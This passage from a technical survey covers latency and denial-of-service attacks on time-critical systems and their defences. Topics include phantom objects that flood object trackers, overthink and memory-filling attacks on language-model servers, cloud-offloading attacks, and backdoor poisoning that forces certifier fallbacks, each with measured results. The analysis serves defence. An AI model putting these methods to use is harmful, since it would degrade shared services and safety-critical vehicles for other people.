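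The drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. The table shows results for one detector, YOLOv5, under the *Phantom Sponges* attack. The score, out of 100, measures how well the detector finds and labels objects.

| Image collection | Normal images, standard training | Normal images, robust training | Attacked images, standard training | Attacked images, robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
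| PASCAL VOC (general) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 7.5 | 61.3 |
| COCO (general) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 |
| BDD (driving) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 7.6 | 25.1 |

Wang and colleagues highlight the loss of 4.4 points on the first collection, but the loss on driving images was 16.1 points, almost a third of the original score. Driving images have small objects and a lot of background, which gives an attacker more space and makes it harder to train the detector to ignore phantoms without also missing real pedestrians and cars. A car would detect objects less accurately on every journey, even when no one was attacking it.

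### Caps before and after a stage

A simpler defence is to limit the number of boxes. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues distinguish between caps on the work that enters a stage and caps on the results that leave it. If 9,000 boxes reach the filter and the software keeps the best 500 afterwards, the filter has already made up to about 40 million comparisons. If the software cuts the list to 500 before filtering, the filter makes at most 124,750. The cap before filtering, called an admission cap, protects the filter itself, while a cap on the results protects only later stages.

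However, limiting the number of boxes before filtering may remove real objects. The 500 best boxes may include many duplicates of the same few cars, leaving no room for a distant pedestrian. Wang and colleagues note that a suitable limit is hard to choose, because a high one lets phantoms through and a low one rejects real objects in crowded scenes. Shapira and colleagues write that a time limit for processing each image would also help the attacker, because interrupting detection every few frames is itself a failure.

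*TrackFlood* includes a test of an admission cap between the detector and ByteTrack, using the standard attack of 8 steps. The software kept only the most confident boxes in each frame:

| Detector | Cap per frame | Boxes kept in normal images | Slowdown under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
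| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

The strictest cap for RT-DETR removed nearly all of the slowdown but kept only 42% of the boxes from unaltered images. That is a poor trade-off here, because the uncapped system was only 8% slower and had missed no deadlines in the earlier test. A cap would be more useful against a larger number of phantom objects, which Gu and colleagues didn't test. They also counted boxes without checking which were correct, so the lost 58% may include false detections as well as real road users.

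An attacker who knows about the cap could give phantoms higher scores than real objects. The tracker would then finish on time, but with a list of mostly phantoms. Tracks could still accumulate across frames, because the cap applies to each frame separately. With a cap of 10 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker might hold about 300 tracks.

### TrackShield

In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) place the limits inside the tracker, where the work accumulates. They compare the tracker to a supermarket checkout, where limiting how many customers arrive each minute doesn't help if some never leave the queue.

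TrackShield has three parts:

- An admission cap, which is always on, limits both the tracks and the boxes that enter each of ByteTrack's three rounds of matching.
- A monitor compares the number of tracks, their growth and the share of successful matches with normal levels. If a frame looks abnormal, the tracker may start at most 15 new tracks in it.
- If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, the tracker also deletes tracks that seem unreliable, such as very new ones.

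In the main test, the defence capped the three rounds at 24 tracks and 20 boxes, 4 tracks and 19 boxes, and 2 tracks and 4 boxes. The tracker therefore evaluated at most 564 pairs per frame (24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4), whatever the image contained. Without the defence, the attack built up about 1,678 tracks, which would make more than 800,000 pairs with 500 boxes.

Gu and colleagues ran the test on a Jetson AGX Orin with a version of SlowTrack that could change pixels without any limit. The pipeline normally took longer than 33 milliseconds, so they used a deadline of 50:

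| Situation | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | Whole pipeline, p99 | Missed deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| No attack, TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor's limits only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, admission cap only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
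| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The admission cap reduced tracking time the most, but the system had so little slack that it still missed most deadlines until the tracker also deleted tracks. TrackShield added about a millisecond per frame. Without an attack, it lowered a standard tracking accuracy score only from 57.6 to 56.5.

Under attack, however, TrackShield restored the tracker's speed but left it missing almost every real object. The undefended tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real objects (counting an object once for each frame it appeared in) and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported only 36 false objects but missed 12,047 real ones, or 99.8%. The altered images had already corrupted the detector's boxes, and during a sustained alarm TrackShield deletes every new track, real or not. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but degraded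 answer at least gives the car's monitoring and fallback systems a chance to respond, while a stalled tracker leaves the car acting on outdated information about the road. That is true only if the car treats an almost empty list of objects as a warning rather than as evidence that the road is clear.

Results were similar on five other videos, where TrackShield cut tracking time under attack by a factor of 24.5 to 26.9. On a seventh, crowded video, the attack barely worked, raising the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2. TrackShield still cut the number of tracks to 4, so the defence itself could make the car stop tracking most real objects even when an attack fails.

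Where a cap sits within the tracker also matters. When Gu and colleagues added a similar defence to a version of BoT-SORT that compares the appearance of objects, tracking time under attack fell only from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame. Nearly all of the remaining time was spent in a network that examined every box before the cap applied. A cap between the detector and the tracker, like the one in *TrackFlood*, would limit that work too, and a designer could use both caps.

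Gu and colleagues set TrackShield's limits using normal frames from the same videos they tested it on. A car that drives from an empty road into a busy city centre would need limits that suit both. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker couldn't exceed the cap of 564 pairs, but could target steps that the cap doesn't cover or keep the changes too small to trigger the monitor.

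## Overloading a shared AI service

Other users' requests can delay a system that relies on a shared model, even if the system's own inputs are clean. To delay a car's perception, by contrast, an attacker has to change the images from that car's own cameras.

Shared AI services slow down in practice. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*, reported degraded performance on December 1 and did not mention an attack. Researchers have tried the attacks in this section only on their own machines or in simulated queues. These attacks targeted learned models and the fixed rules that schedule the models' work.

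### A queue near its capacity

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. Requests arrive at random, each needs a random amount of work (10 milliseconds on average), and the server handles one at a time. The mean time between a request's arrival and its answer is then

1/(capacity − arrivals).

With 40 arrivals a second, this is 1/60 of a second, or 16.7 milliseconds. The table shows what happens if demand grows 2.16-fold:

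| Arrivals per second, before and after | Mean time before | Mean time after | Slower than 100 ms before | Slower than 100 ms after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 → 43.2 | 12.5 ms | 17.6 ms | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 40 → 86.4 | 16.7 ms | 73.5 ms | 0.2% | 26% |
| 45 → 97.2 | 18.2 ms | 357 ms | 0.4% | 76% |

At 97.2 arrivals a second, an average of about 35 requests are ahead of each new one. If normal demand were 47 requests a second, the same increase would exceed the server's capacity, and the queue would grow for as long as the extra demand lasted. An attacker therefore gains most by attacking at a busy hour, and an operator who saves money by keeping servers busy reduces the extra traffic the attacker needs.

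### Making small devices ask for help

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker can raise demand without sending more requests. The attack targeted EdgeBoost, a published design in which a small device recognises images and passes the difficult ones to a larger model in the cloud.

The device estimates a probability for each of 100 kinds of object. If the highest probability exceeds the second highest by less than 0.72, the device sends the image to the cloud. The device takes 1.3 milliseconds and is right 74% of the time, while the cloud model takes 27.4 milliseconds and is right 91% of the time. Normally, 46% of images go to the cloud, and the combined system is right about 90% of the time.

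The attacker alters its own images so that the model's two best guesses look almost equally likely. Changes of at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. Crafted changes of half a step had nearly the same effect, while random noise of that size had almost none. But an attacker who can choose which images to send doesn't need to alter them, because many ordinary images are ambiguous enough to go to the cloud.

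Gu and colleagues then fed measured processing times into a simulated queue. Fifty clients each submitted one image a second, and the cloud could handle 36.5 a second, with room for 64 requests. When half the clients attacked, total load on the cloud rose from 63% to 100% of its capacity, so the 2.16-fold increase applied only to the attackers' share. The effect on honest clients' tail latency (p99) depended on how requests arrived:

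| Arrival pattern | p99 without attack | p99 under attack | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.46× |
| Regular, all clients at once | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26× |
| Regular, at different moments | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8× |
| In batches of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.44× |

The third column hardly varies because the queue was full or nearly full, and 64 requests at 27.4 milliseconds each take 1.75 seconds. Once the queue is full, the service refuses requests instead of delaying them further. The increase therefore depends mostly on how fast the service was before the attack. With 30 images a second instead of 50, the attack raised tail latency only 1.6-fold.

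The simulated cloud had one server that handled one request at a time and could not add capacity. A real service might reduce delays by adding servers, but its operator would have to pay for them. The simulation also left out network delay.

### Long answers and full memory

Language models are more exposed because longer answers take more computation. *ReasoningBomb* notes that a service can limit the length of a prompt, but the sender still influences the much longer reasoning that follows. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models may repeat the same reasoning when a question lacks a necessary fact, instead of declining to answer. For example, someone could ask how far a train travels at 80 kilometres an hour without saying for how long. The survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues cites a report of a harmless-looking prompt that led to tens of thousands of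 tokens of reasoning.

However, a long answer mainly delays the person who asked for it. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested this with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM processes many requests at once and starts a waiting request when another finishes. If it has room for, say, 16 requests, an attacker's long answer occupies one place while short requests keep passing through the other 15. Even when 50% to 75% of requests came from an attacker who prolonged the output, other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

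The requests also share memory, because the server has to store data about every token of every unfinished answer. Wang and colleagues' attack exploits this in two stages:

1. The attacker sends prompts that produce long answers until the memory is nearly full. The scheduler admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first in line doesn't fit, everyone behind it waits, including users with very short requests.
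2. The attacker then adds small requests. When the running answers need more memory than the server has, the scheduler removes the most recently admitted one and later has to redo its work.

The attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the pauses between tokens in its own answers, because the server slows down slightly as memory fills. The table compares the average wait for the first token with that under an older attack, which prolongs reasoning without tracking the memory:

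| Model | No attack | Older attack | Memory attack with ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s |

Each memory attack in the table cost less than a dollar at typical prices. Wang and colleagues conclude that attackers should target the scheduler rather than the model, but their results don't separate the two so clearly. The older attack caused long waits on Gemma3-12B and DeepSeek-R1, and on DeepSeek-R1 it did more harm than the new one. Long answers seem to harm other users mainly when they fill the shared memory, and an attacker can fill that memory with or without tracking it.

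The evidence about live services is indirect, because Wang and colleagues attacked only their own servers and only observed a live one. On the live service, the longest pause between pieces of text was 66 milliseconds at low load and 1.3 seconds at high load. Ordinary customers can therefore notice each other's load on a real service, although only 56 of almost four million pauses exceeded one second.

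### Reasoning against a deadline

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured how much a busy server delays reasoning answers when there is no attacker. They ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoning answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server's total output tripled, so an operator who looked only at throughput would have seen an improvement.

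Each reasoning answer had about 1,400 tokens, and the server generated it at half the previous speed. Of the 48 seconds of extra delay, 40 came after the first token, so a test that measures only the wait for the first token would miss most of the added delay. Answers without reasoning, which had seven tokens, took 14.2 seconds instead of 2.6 and still met the deadline.

In another test, Barazandeh and colleagues kept the number of requests at 56 but made 42 of them require long reasoning. This slowed short answers by only 0.15 seconds, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' first finding. A client that needs long answers is therefore much more vulnerable to many other requests than one that needs short answers. All the requests in these tests arrived at once, which strains a server more than a steady flow does.

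Deadlines may also eliminate the most useful answers. In 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejected the sample if no answer arrived in time. Accepting a good sample earned one point and accepting a bad one lost a point. The model reasoned longest where its answer was worth most. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, reasoned answers that arrived late would have gained an average of 0.25 points over rejecting the sample, compared with 0.05 for those that arrived on time.

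### Documented and supposed uses

The best-documented deadlines are in automated laboratories. Barazandeh and colleagues cite one laboratory where equipment must stop a chemical reaction after 35 seconds, and others where language models plan and run experiments. But the decisions in their own study were artificial, and they don't report any laboratory losing a sample because a shared model was busy.

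Robots are a plausible target for slowdown attacks, and researchers have tested one. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) placed text in road scenes to make models that read images reason for longer. One example combined a calculation, a moral dilemma and a request for a simple program. The strongest version made an answer take 6.96 times as long, and printed text made one take up to 4.74 times as long. The attack slows the victim's own request, wherever the model runs. The paper doesn't describe a real incident.

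It is well established that shared models slow down under load, but the urgent decisions that depend on them are mostly hypothetical. GateDrain used a standard collection of small photographs, not images from a time-critical application. Brokers do now allow trading agents, but the tests described earlier used daily prices.

### Limits on output

The simplest protection is to limit the length of answers. Wang and colleagues' attack failed to lengthen the wait for the first token on Llama-3.1-8B, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens and tended to stop early. The time between tokens still rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds, so answers took longer to finish.

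A token limit strict enough to guarantee a deadline may cut off the reasoning. On Barazandeh and colleagues' busy server, a 45-second deadline left time for roughly 600 tokens, while the median reasoning answer needed about 1,260. A client can instead request a quick answer and a reasoned one together, and use the quick one if the reasoned one is late. In a replay of recorded answers, this did slightly better than either alone, but it cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. Requesting both answers also adds load to a service that may already be overloaded.

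Changing the scheduler could help without shortening answers. If small requests could go ahead of a large one that doesn't fit in memory, most of the blocking would disappear, though a stream of small requests could then keep the large one waiting. Wang and colleagues suggest this change but didn't test it. They found that spreading the model over eight graphics processors, which provided more memory, neutralised an attack of fixed strength.

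### Quotas, priority and a global cap

Gu and colleagues tested a set of protections called *Bounded Escalation* on the GateDrain system. It doesn't try to recognise altered images. Instead, it limits who may use the cloud and how often:

- A quota lets each client send about 0.69 images a second to the cloud, with up to five saved for a burst.
- Half the places in the queue are closed to unknown clients, meaning those who haven't proved their identity.
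- The server always takes a waiting request from a known client first.
- An optional global cap admits about 15 images a second from all unknown clients together.

If the cloud refuses an image, the device uses its own first answer as a fallback. In the hardest test, 25 attackers posed as 250 clients, each of which sent the cloud only one image every ten seconds:

| Protection | p99, known clients | p99, all honest clients | Refusals, honest unknown clients |
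| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Quotas only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without global cap | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Quotas work against an attacker with few accounts. When the 25 attackers used one identity each, quotas reduced known clients' tail latency to 252 milliseconds. When the attackers split the same traffic among 250 identities, each identity stayed below its quota, and the quotas no longer protected known clients.

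Priority protects known clients almost completely, but honest unknown clients then wait behind them as well as among the attackers. The global cap reduces the delay for everyone the cloud accepts. Adding it cut honest clients' tail latency from 1,600 to 85 milliseconds but raised the refusal rate for honest unknown clients from 2.8% to 52.1%.

Attackers sent the cloud 25 images a second and honest unknown clients sent about 6, for a total of 31. A cap of 15 images a second admits just under half of these and can't distinguish the two groups, which explains the refusals. Raising the cap to 32 reduced refusals to about 3%, but tail latency rose to 1.5 seconds.

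Part of the improvement in latency comes from excluding refused requests from the table's latency figures. Gu and colleagues estimate that the fallback answers would lower accuracy for all honest clients from 89.7% to 85.5%. The global cap alone, without quotas or priority, gave similar latency and refusals at the same setting. Quotas and priority matter if the operator loosens the cap, because they keep known clients protected.

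Even when nobody attacked, the protections raised tail latency for unknown clients from 166 to 260 milliseconds and refused slightly more than 1% of requests to the cloud. A service could avoid most of this harm to honest clients by getting them to identify themselves, but an attacker who took over a known client's account would also gain priority, a case Gu and colleagues didn't test.

### Lost throughput or lost data

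Limits can also move the damage to another part of the system. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked chains of models in which the first model's output determines which others run. They built a traffic-monitoring chain from trained models, with queues like those in production systems, but did not test a chain already in use.

A detector in this chain sends each person it finds to face recognition and each car to a number-plate reader, which needs about 32 times as much computation. The attack alters images so that the detector finds many false cars. For ten images, the number of plate readings rose from 6 to 9,315, and throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images a second. The earlier attacks on driving perception also create false objects, but AESOP is designed to create the kind that causes the most computation later in the chain.

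| Protection under attack | Images per second | Detections discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.006 | 0% |
| Stricter confidence threshold | 0.009 | 0% |
| Stricter threshold and batches of 16 | 0.018 | 0% |
| Batches of 16 and limited queues | 0.354 | 96.7% |
| All three | 0.396 | 96.4% |

Limited queues restored 50% to 69% of normal throughput, depending on the other settings, by discarding about 96% of detections. Without an attack, the same queues discarded nothing. An operator who monitored only throughput might therefore think the system had largely recovered.

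Li and colleagues say that such a system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles. That is an extrapolation, because every image in this test was altered and the researchers didn't count how many of the discarded detections were real. Even without an attack, the chain took more than a second per image, which is slow for monitoring traffic.

The protections worked better when attacks were rare. Without protection, altering one image in 100 cut throughput from 0.66 to 0.32 images a second. Batching and a stricter threshold raised it to 0.69 without discarding detections from a queue, although the plate reader still did far more work than usual. When one image in ten was altered, throughput with the same two protections was only 0.11 images a second.

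Li and colleagues suggest giving each branch of the chain its own work budget, so that a sudden rise in plate readings would set off a visible warning. They haven't tested this. A budget would keep false cars from using up the time for face recognition, but the plate reader would still need a way to choose which cars to process.

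## What exposes a time-critical system, and which protections fit

The length of the decision window alone doesn't determine how exposed a system is. MakerDAO's bidders failed with ten minutes to act, while some driving systems met a 33-millisecond deadline under attack. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | What was flooded or falsified | Decision window | Who gained | Evidence | Protection |
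| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled orders on Nasdaq | Data feeds flooded | Microseconds to milliseconds | Unknown | Deployment, but intent unproven | Message limits |
| MakerDAO auctions | Ethereum's transaction queue flooded | 10 minutes | Zero bidders, who may not have caused the flood | Deployment | Longer window, then a new type of auction |
| Price-prediction models | Order book falsified | Up to 10 seconds in the main test | No reliable profit shown | Recorded data and simulated markets | Order checks and surveillance |
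| News-reading traders | Headlines falsified, sometimes by mistake | Seconds to minutes | No known gain for the sender | Deployment for three false reports, simulation for AI agents | Several agents (tested), source checks (untested) |
| Stale quotes | Nothing | Microseconds | Fast traders | Deployment | Deliberate delay |
| Driving perception | Images falsified, flooding later steps | 33 to 100 milliseconds | Nobody, damage only | Recorded video, simulators and projectors | Robust training and admission caps |
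| Shared AI services | Queue or memory flooded | 45 seconds in one test | Nobody, damage only | Researchers' own servers and simulated queues | Quotas, priority and caps |

The clearest profits went to the zero bidders and the fast stock traders, who took advantage of other people's late reactions but may not have attacked anything. The experiments with crafted inputs show what an attacker could damage, but none shows a reliable profit.

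Those experiments targeted learned models, while MakerDAO's bidders apparently followed fixed rules. The stock traders' programs could have been either kind.

### From a slow component to a missed deadline

In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether extra work in one component harms the whole system. They studied learned models, but the conditions also apply to systems that follow fixed rules.

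Slowing one stage substantially delays the whole system only if that stage takes up enough of the total time. An attack called Groundswell multiplied the number of boxes reaching a detector's filter by about 188, but the whole process took only 2.7 times as long (41.4 milliseconds instead of 15.2). But an attacker can sometimes choose what to slow. In one chain of models, attacking the route that required the most computation increased computation 2,407-fold, compared with 117-fold for attacking the most vulnerable single model.

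An attack must also be able to slow the system enough to use up its slack. An attacker can't push a model beyond its output limit, but developers often set that limit high. Gu and colleagues cite a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. If a typical translation takes 25 tokens, such a limit lets an attacker multiply the work by at least 20, whereas a limit of 100 tokens would allow only a factor of four.

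Existing caps turn delay into lost data or shortened answers, as the limited queues did in the traffic-monitoring chain. An operator has to count these losses as well as late answers.

Delays can also build up. In MakerDAO's auctions, one dropped bid blocked every later bid from the same address, so a brief shortage of space had a lasting effect. For systems like this, backlog size and recovery time after an attack matter more than the delay to any single request.

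Shared resources spread the harm to other users, but only if the service is busy enough. In their GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues derive the share of traffic that attackers must control to use up a cloud service's capacity:

φ* = (μ/Λ − q_b) / (q_a − q_b)

Here μ is the number of images the cloud can process per second, and Λ is the number clients submit per second. q_b and q_a are the shares of honest and altered images that go to the cloud. With μ = 36.5, Λ = 50, q_b = 0.46 and q_a = 1, attackers need to submit half of all images to fill the service. If clients submitted 70 images a second, 11% would be enough. At 30 images a second the formula gives 140%, so the attack couldn't fill the service even if every client took part.

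How a system handles a late answer can matter as much as the delay. Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, simulated a road in South Carolina where connected cars receive the timing of traffic lights by radio. An attacker sent 1,000 junk packets a second to cars that could process only 600. After half a second without a valid message, a car began a one-second switch to its fallback. Depending on the test, it then followed fixed rules either to stop before the junction or to keep driving on its own sensors.

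The flood increased red-light running by 68% among cars that kept driving and by 12% among cars that stopped, though the 12% increase was not statistically significant. The simulation exaggerates the danger of driving on, because its cars couldn't detect a red light, while a real car's cameras often can. Stopping also delays the cars behind, but Bello and colleagues counted only dangerous events and didn't measure the lost time.

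Much of the message loss in the simulation occurred without an attacker. When 90% of cars were connected, they crowded the radio channel so much that only 26% of messages arrived, and the flood reduced this to about 18%.

### Conditions for steering

An attacker can steer a system without slowing it down, so steering depends on other conditions:

- Anyone can write to the system's inputs. Any trader can add orders to an order book, and anyone can post a headline, but few people can alter a car's camera feed.
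- The system has no time to verify what it reads, or doesn't use the time it has.
- Many systems read the same source, so one error affects them all together.
- The attacker has a way to profit, such as trading against the victim. Otherwise, only people who want to cause damage have a reason to attack.

Two lending programs, Venus Protocol and Blizz Finance, lost money in May 2022 under most of these conditions, although nobody had falsified anything. The cryptocurrency Luna had collapsed, and Chainlink, a service that supplies prices to programs on blockchains, suspended its Luna feed. Both lending programs relied on this feed and kept using its last price. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Venus valued Luna at about $0.107 when the market price was closer to $0.01.

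Luna worth $100,000 therefore counted as collateral worth more than $1 million, and attackers deposited it to borrow other currencies. Venus lost about $11 million and Blizz more than $8.3 million, according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. Unlike a high-frequency trader, a lending program has time to check a second source before it accepts collateral. Venus and Blizz apparently had no rule for rejecting outdated prices.

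### When waiting is worth it

A system should wait as long as the expected loss that further checking avoids exceeds the cost of waiting. Let R(t) be the expected loss from acting on wrong information after checking for a time t, and let C(t) be the cost of having waited that long. Waiting for another interval Δ is worthwhile if

R(t) − R(t + Δ) > C(t + Δ) − C(t).

*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) derives a similar rule for switching to a safe mode. A system should switch when the expected reduction in later costs exceeds the cost of switching plus the loss of service.

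The table applies the waiting rule to an auction and a braking car. All the figures are invented, and the example assumes that each wait halves the chance of an error.

| | Auction | Braking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible error | Congestion is blocking better bids | The obstacle is a phantom |
| Chance of an error at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Loss from acting on the error | $5,000 | $200 |
| Length of each wait | 10 minutes | 50 milliseconds |
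| Expected loss avoided by the first wait | $500 | $20 |
| Cost of the first wait | $5 | $8,000 |

In the auction, the second wait avoids an expected loss of $250, the third $125, and so on, halving each time. The seventh avoids $7.81, but the eighth avoids only $3.91, which is less than its $5 cost. The auction should therefore stay open for another 70 minutes.

The car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) and can slow by 8 metres a second every second, so it needs about 14 metres to stop, which is exactly the distance to the obstacle. If it waits 50 milliseconds before braking, it travels another 0.75 metres and would hit a real obstacle at about 12.5 kilometres an hour. With an 80% chance that the obstacle is real and an assumed cost of $10,000 for such a collision, waiting costs $8,000 on average. The car should brake immediately, even though one time in five the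 obstacle won't be real.

If the obstacle were 60 metres away, the car would have about three seconds to check before it had to brake. A car therefore sometimes has time to wait, and the harm from waiting rises sharply only when that time runs out.

A system that decides one interval at a time whether to keep waiting can act too early. If an official denial of a false headline usually takes three minutes, waiting one minute avoids almost none of the loss, but waiting three may avoid most of it. A trader therefore has to compare the benefit of the full three-minute wait with its full cost. Waiting is useless if the attacker controls the information that arrives in the meantime.

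### Delays that help the attacker

Blizz Finance blamed part of its loss on its *time lock*, a deliberate delay on changes to the program, including the decision to stop accepting Luna. crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* quotes the team as saying that attackers had drained the program "before we could pause due to our timelock". The team stood to benefit from this explanation, and it also blamed Chainlink for suspending the feed.

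MakerDAO's defenders could stop its delayed price feed immediately, but Blizz's time lock slowed its defenders while anyone could keep borrowing. Under the waiting rule, the cost of a delay has to include whatever an attacker can take before the delay ends.

A delay can also make flooding easier. If 1,000 requests arrive every second, the system holds 1,000 requests at any moment with a one-second delay and 10,000 with a ten-second delay. When storage is limited, a longer delay leaves less free space, so an attacker needs fewer requests to fill it.

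### Matching protections to failures

A protection that works against one kind of failure may do nothing against another:

| Failure | Suitable protection | Main cost | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False inputs | Validation, including provenance checks | Time, and true information that the system rejects | The attacker controls the source used for checking |
| Floods | Admission caps and quotas | Honest inputs that the system drops or refuses | The attacker uses many identities or imitates valuable inputs |
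| Independent noise | Redundancy, such as extra sensors | Equipment, computation or time | One cause affects several sensors |
| Late answers | A fallback | A worse answer or an interrupted service | The attacker benefits from the fallback |

Validating an input requires information that the attacker doesn't control. Cleaning up a suspicious input is a weaker protection. Gu and colleagues report that twelve ways of filtering or compressing images failed against the GateDrain attack once the attacker adapted to them, and at least 99.8% of the altered images again went to the cloud.

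A system can sometimes reduce the checking it has to do before the deadline by gathering independent information in advance. Gu and colleagues describe a defence that compares traffic signs with older street photographs and takes a majority vote. In its developers' tests, it stopped every attempt to falsify a sign, but nobody has tested it against attacks that cause delay. It also can't help with pedestrians, roadworks or anything else that wasn't there when the photographs were taken.

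Redundancy works well against independent errors. Suppose a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors report an obstacle, and each sensor independently gives a false report 1% of the time. The car would brake unnecessarily about 0.03% of the time.

An attacker can remove this advantage. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) explains that an attacker can trigger a safety mechanism that needs M of N signals by faking M of them, or disable it with a denial-of-service attack. For the car, two false signals are enough. If two sensors rely on the same camera, fooling that camera is enough. Requiring all three sensors to agree makes a false obstacle harder to create, but an attacker can then stop the car from braking for a real obstacle by blocking any one sensor.

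### Fallbacks as targets

Some attackers want the system to use its fallback, so they only have to trigger it. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrates this experimentally on learned models. It studies *certifiers*, programs that check whether small changes to an input could have altered a neural network's answer. If the certifier can't rule this out, the system discards the answer and uses its fallback.

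Lorenz and colleagues added a small amount of corrupted data to the network's training so that a hidden mark in later inputs would make the certifier reject the network's answers. Corrupting 1% of the training data cut the share of answers the certifier could approve by as much as 95 percentage points. The certifier's remaining guarantees were still valid, but after a drop that large, the fallback has to handle most inputs.

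An attacker can also trigger a fallback just by causing delay. Tavori, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *Denial of Deadline*, studied a driving system that runs a small object detector on board and sends one video frame in every 5 to 10 to a more accurate detector in the cloud. The system uses the cloud's answer if it arrives within 250 milliseconds, and otherwise keeps the small detector's answer. The cloud service adds servers when demand rises, but they take time to start. The attack exploits this lag:

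1. The attacker sends a short burst of valid requests, and a queue forms before the extra servers are ready.
2. Other users' cloud answers arrive late, so their systems discard them.
3. The attacker waits until the service has shut down the extra servers, then sends another burst.

About 4,000 such requests raised 99th-percentile latency in a simulated cloud from 92 milliseconds to 2 seconds. When Tavori and colleagues replayed the delays on recorded driving video, tracking quality fell by an average of 7.0 points on a 100-point scale, almost to the level of the small detector alone. The loss ranged from 2.0 to 18.7 points depending on which part of the video the bursts affected, and the system lost nearly half its accuracy at tracking trucks.

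An operator who checked only whether the system was still returning results would have missed the attack, because every frame got a result on time. The fallback limited the damage, since discarding the cloud's results can't make the system worse than its small detector. Improving that detector would leave an attacker less to gain. Ordinary network trouble can have the same effect as the attack. Tavori and colleagues cite measurements of a 5G network where the median round trip was 68 milliseconds but the 99th percentile was 3 seconds.

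Asking a person for help is another fallback with limited capacity. On December 20, 2025, an accidental power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some replies and added to congestion. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the backlog may not explain every stopped car.

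A company that plans its staffing for independent requests can have far too few people when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight people are busy. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car each hour, the company needs at least 83. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the taxis were also blocking one another, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Waymo is giving its cars more information about outages so that they can act more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

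People have also deliberately stopped Waymo's cars. Since September 2026, a man in Denver has thrown eggs at the company's taxis about 30 times, according to police reports described in Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that he pulls in front of a taxi and then traps it with cones, which the car treats as marking a closed area. The incidents have cost Waymo only about $2,000. They are weak evidence of a flaw specific to automated cars, because a car parked across the lane would also stop a human driver. However, a human could get out and move the cones.

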